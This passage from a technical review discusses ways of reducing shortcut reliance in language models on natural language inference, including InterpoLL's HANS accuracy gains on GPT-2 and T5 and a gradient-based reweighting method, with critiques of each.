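A hypothesis-only classifier can check any labelled dataset, whoever wrote it, and HANS can test any model that can answer a question. The remedies are harder to apply to prompted models. A bias-only model learns its cue from a labelled training set, and filtering by difficulty and reweighting also require a training set. A prompted model has none for the task. Its shortcuts may come from pretraining text that has no inference labels and that outsiders often cannot inspect. A small network trained on a few thousand pairs could learn that "nobody" suggests contradiction, but it could not learn which facts about Texas a large model remembers.

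These methods can be used again when someone fine-tunes a large model on labelled pairs. Korakakis and colleagues did this with InterpoLL, which mixes the representations of examples that contradict the shortcut into those of the other examples. The table shows HANS accuracy after training on MultiNLI.

| Model | Ordinary training | InterpoLL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 61.2% | 67.8% |
| GPT-2 large | 70.8% | 77.4% |
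| T5-large | 77.8% | 82.9% |
| T5-3B | 78.9% | 84.5% |

The gains are about half of BERT-base's with the same method, but they don't shrink from the smaller to the larger model in either family. This is evidence that a remedy can still help at three billion parameters. Korakakis and colleagues did not compare InterpoLL with other debiasing methods on these models, and they again report only the average of the two halves of HANS. GPT-2 and T5 both date from 2019, and Llama 3.1 405B is more than 100 times the size of T5-3B.

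For models that write out their reasoning, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, propose weighting training examples by how each would change the model. An example gets less weight if its gradient differs in direction from the average gradient on a validation set, or if most of its gradient comes from the final answer rather than the reasoning steps. Although the title refers to language models, they tested the method on a network with 3.2 million parameters, using artificial rules such as whether two numbers add up to at least ten.

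The method also alters the gradients of poorly aligned examples by removing the part that lies along the validation gradient. This makes sense when that part points against the validation gradient, but the threshold also includes examples whose gradients partly agree with it, and for these the method removes the useful part. In the experiments, the validation set contained only examples labelled by the true rule, whereas 70% of the training labels followed the shortcut. To use the method on natural language inference, researchers would first need a validation set in which the shortcut doesn't determine the label.
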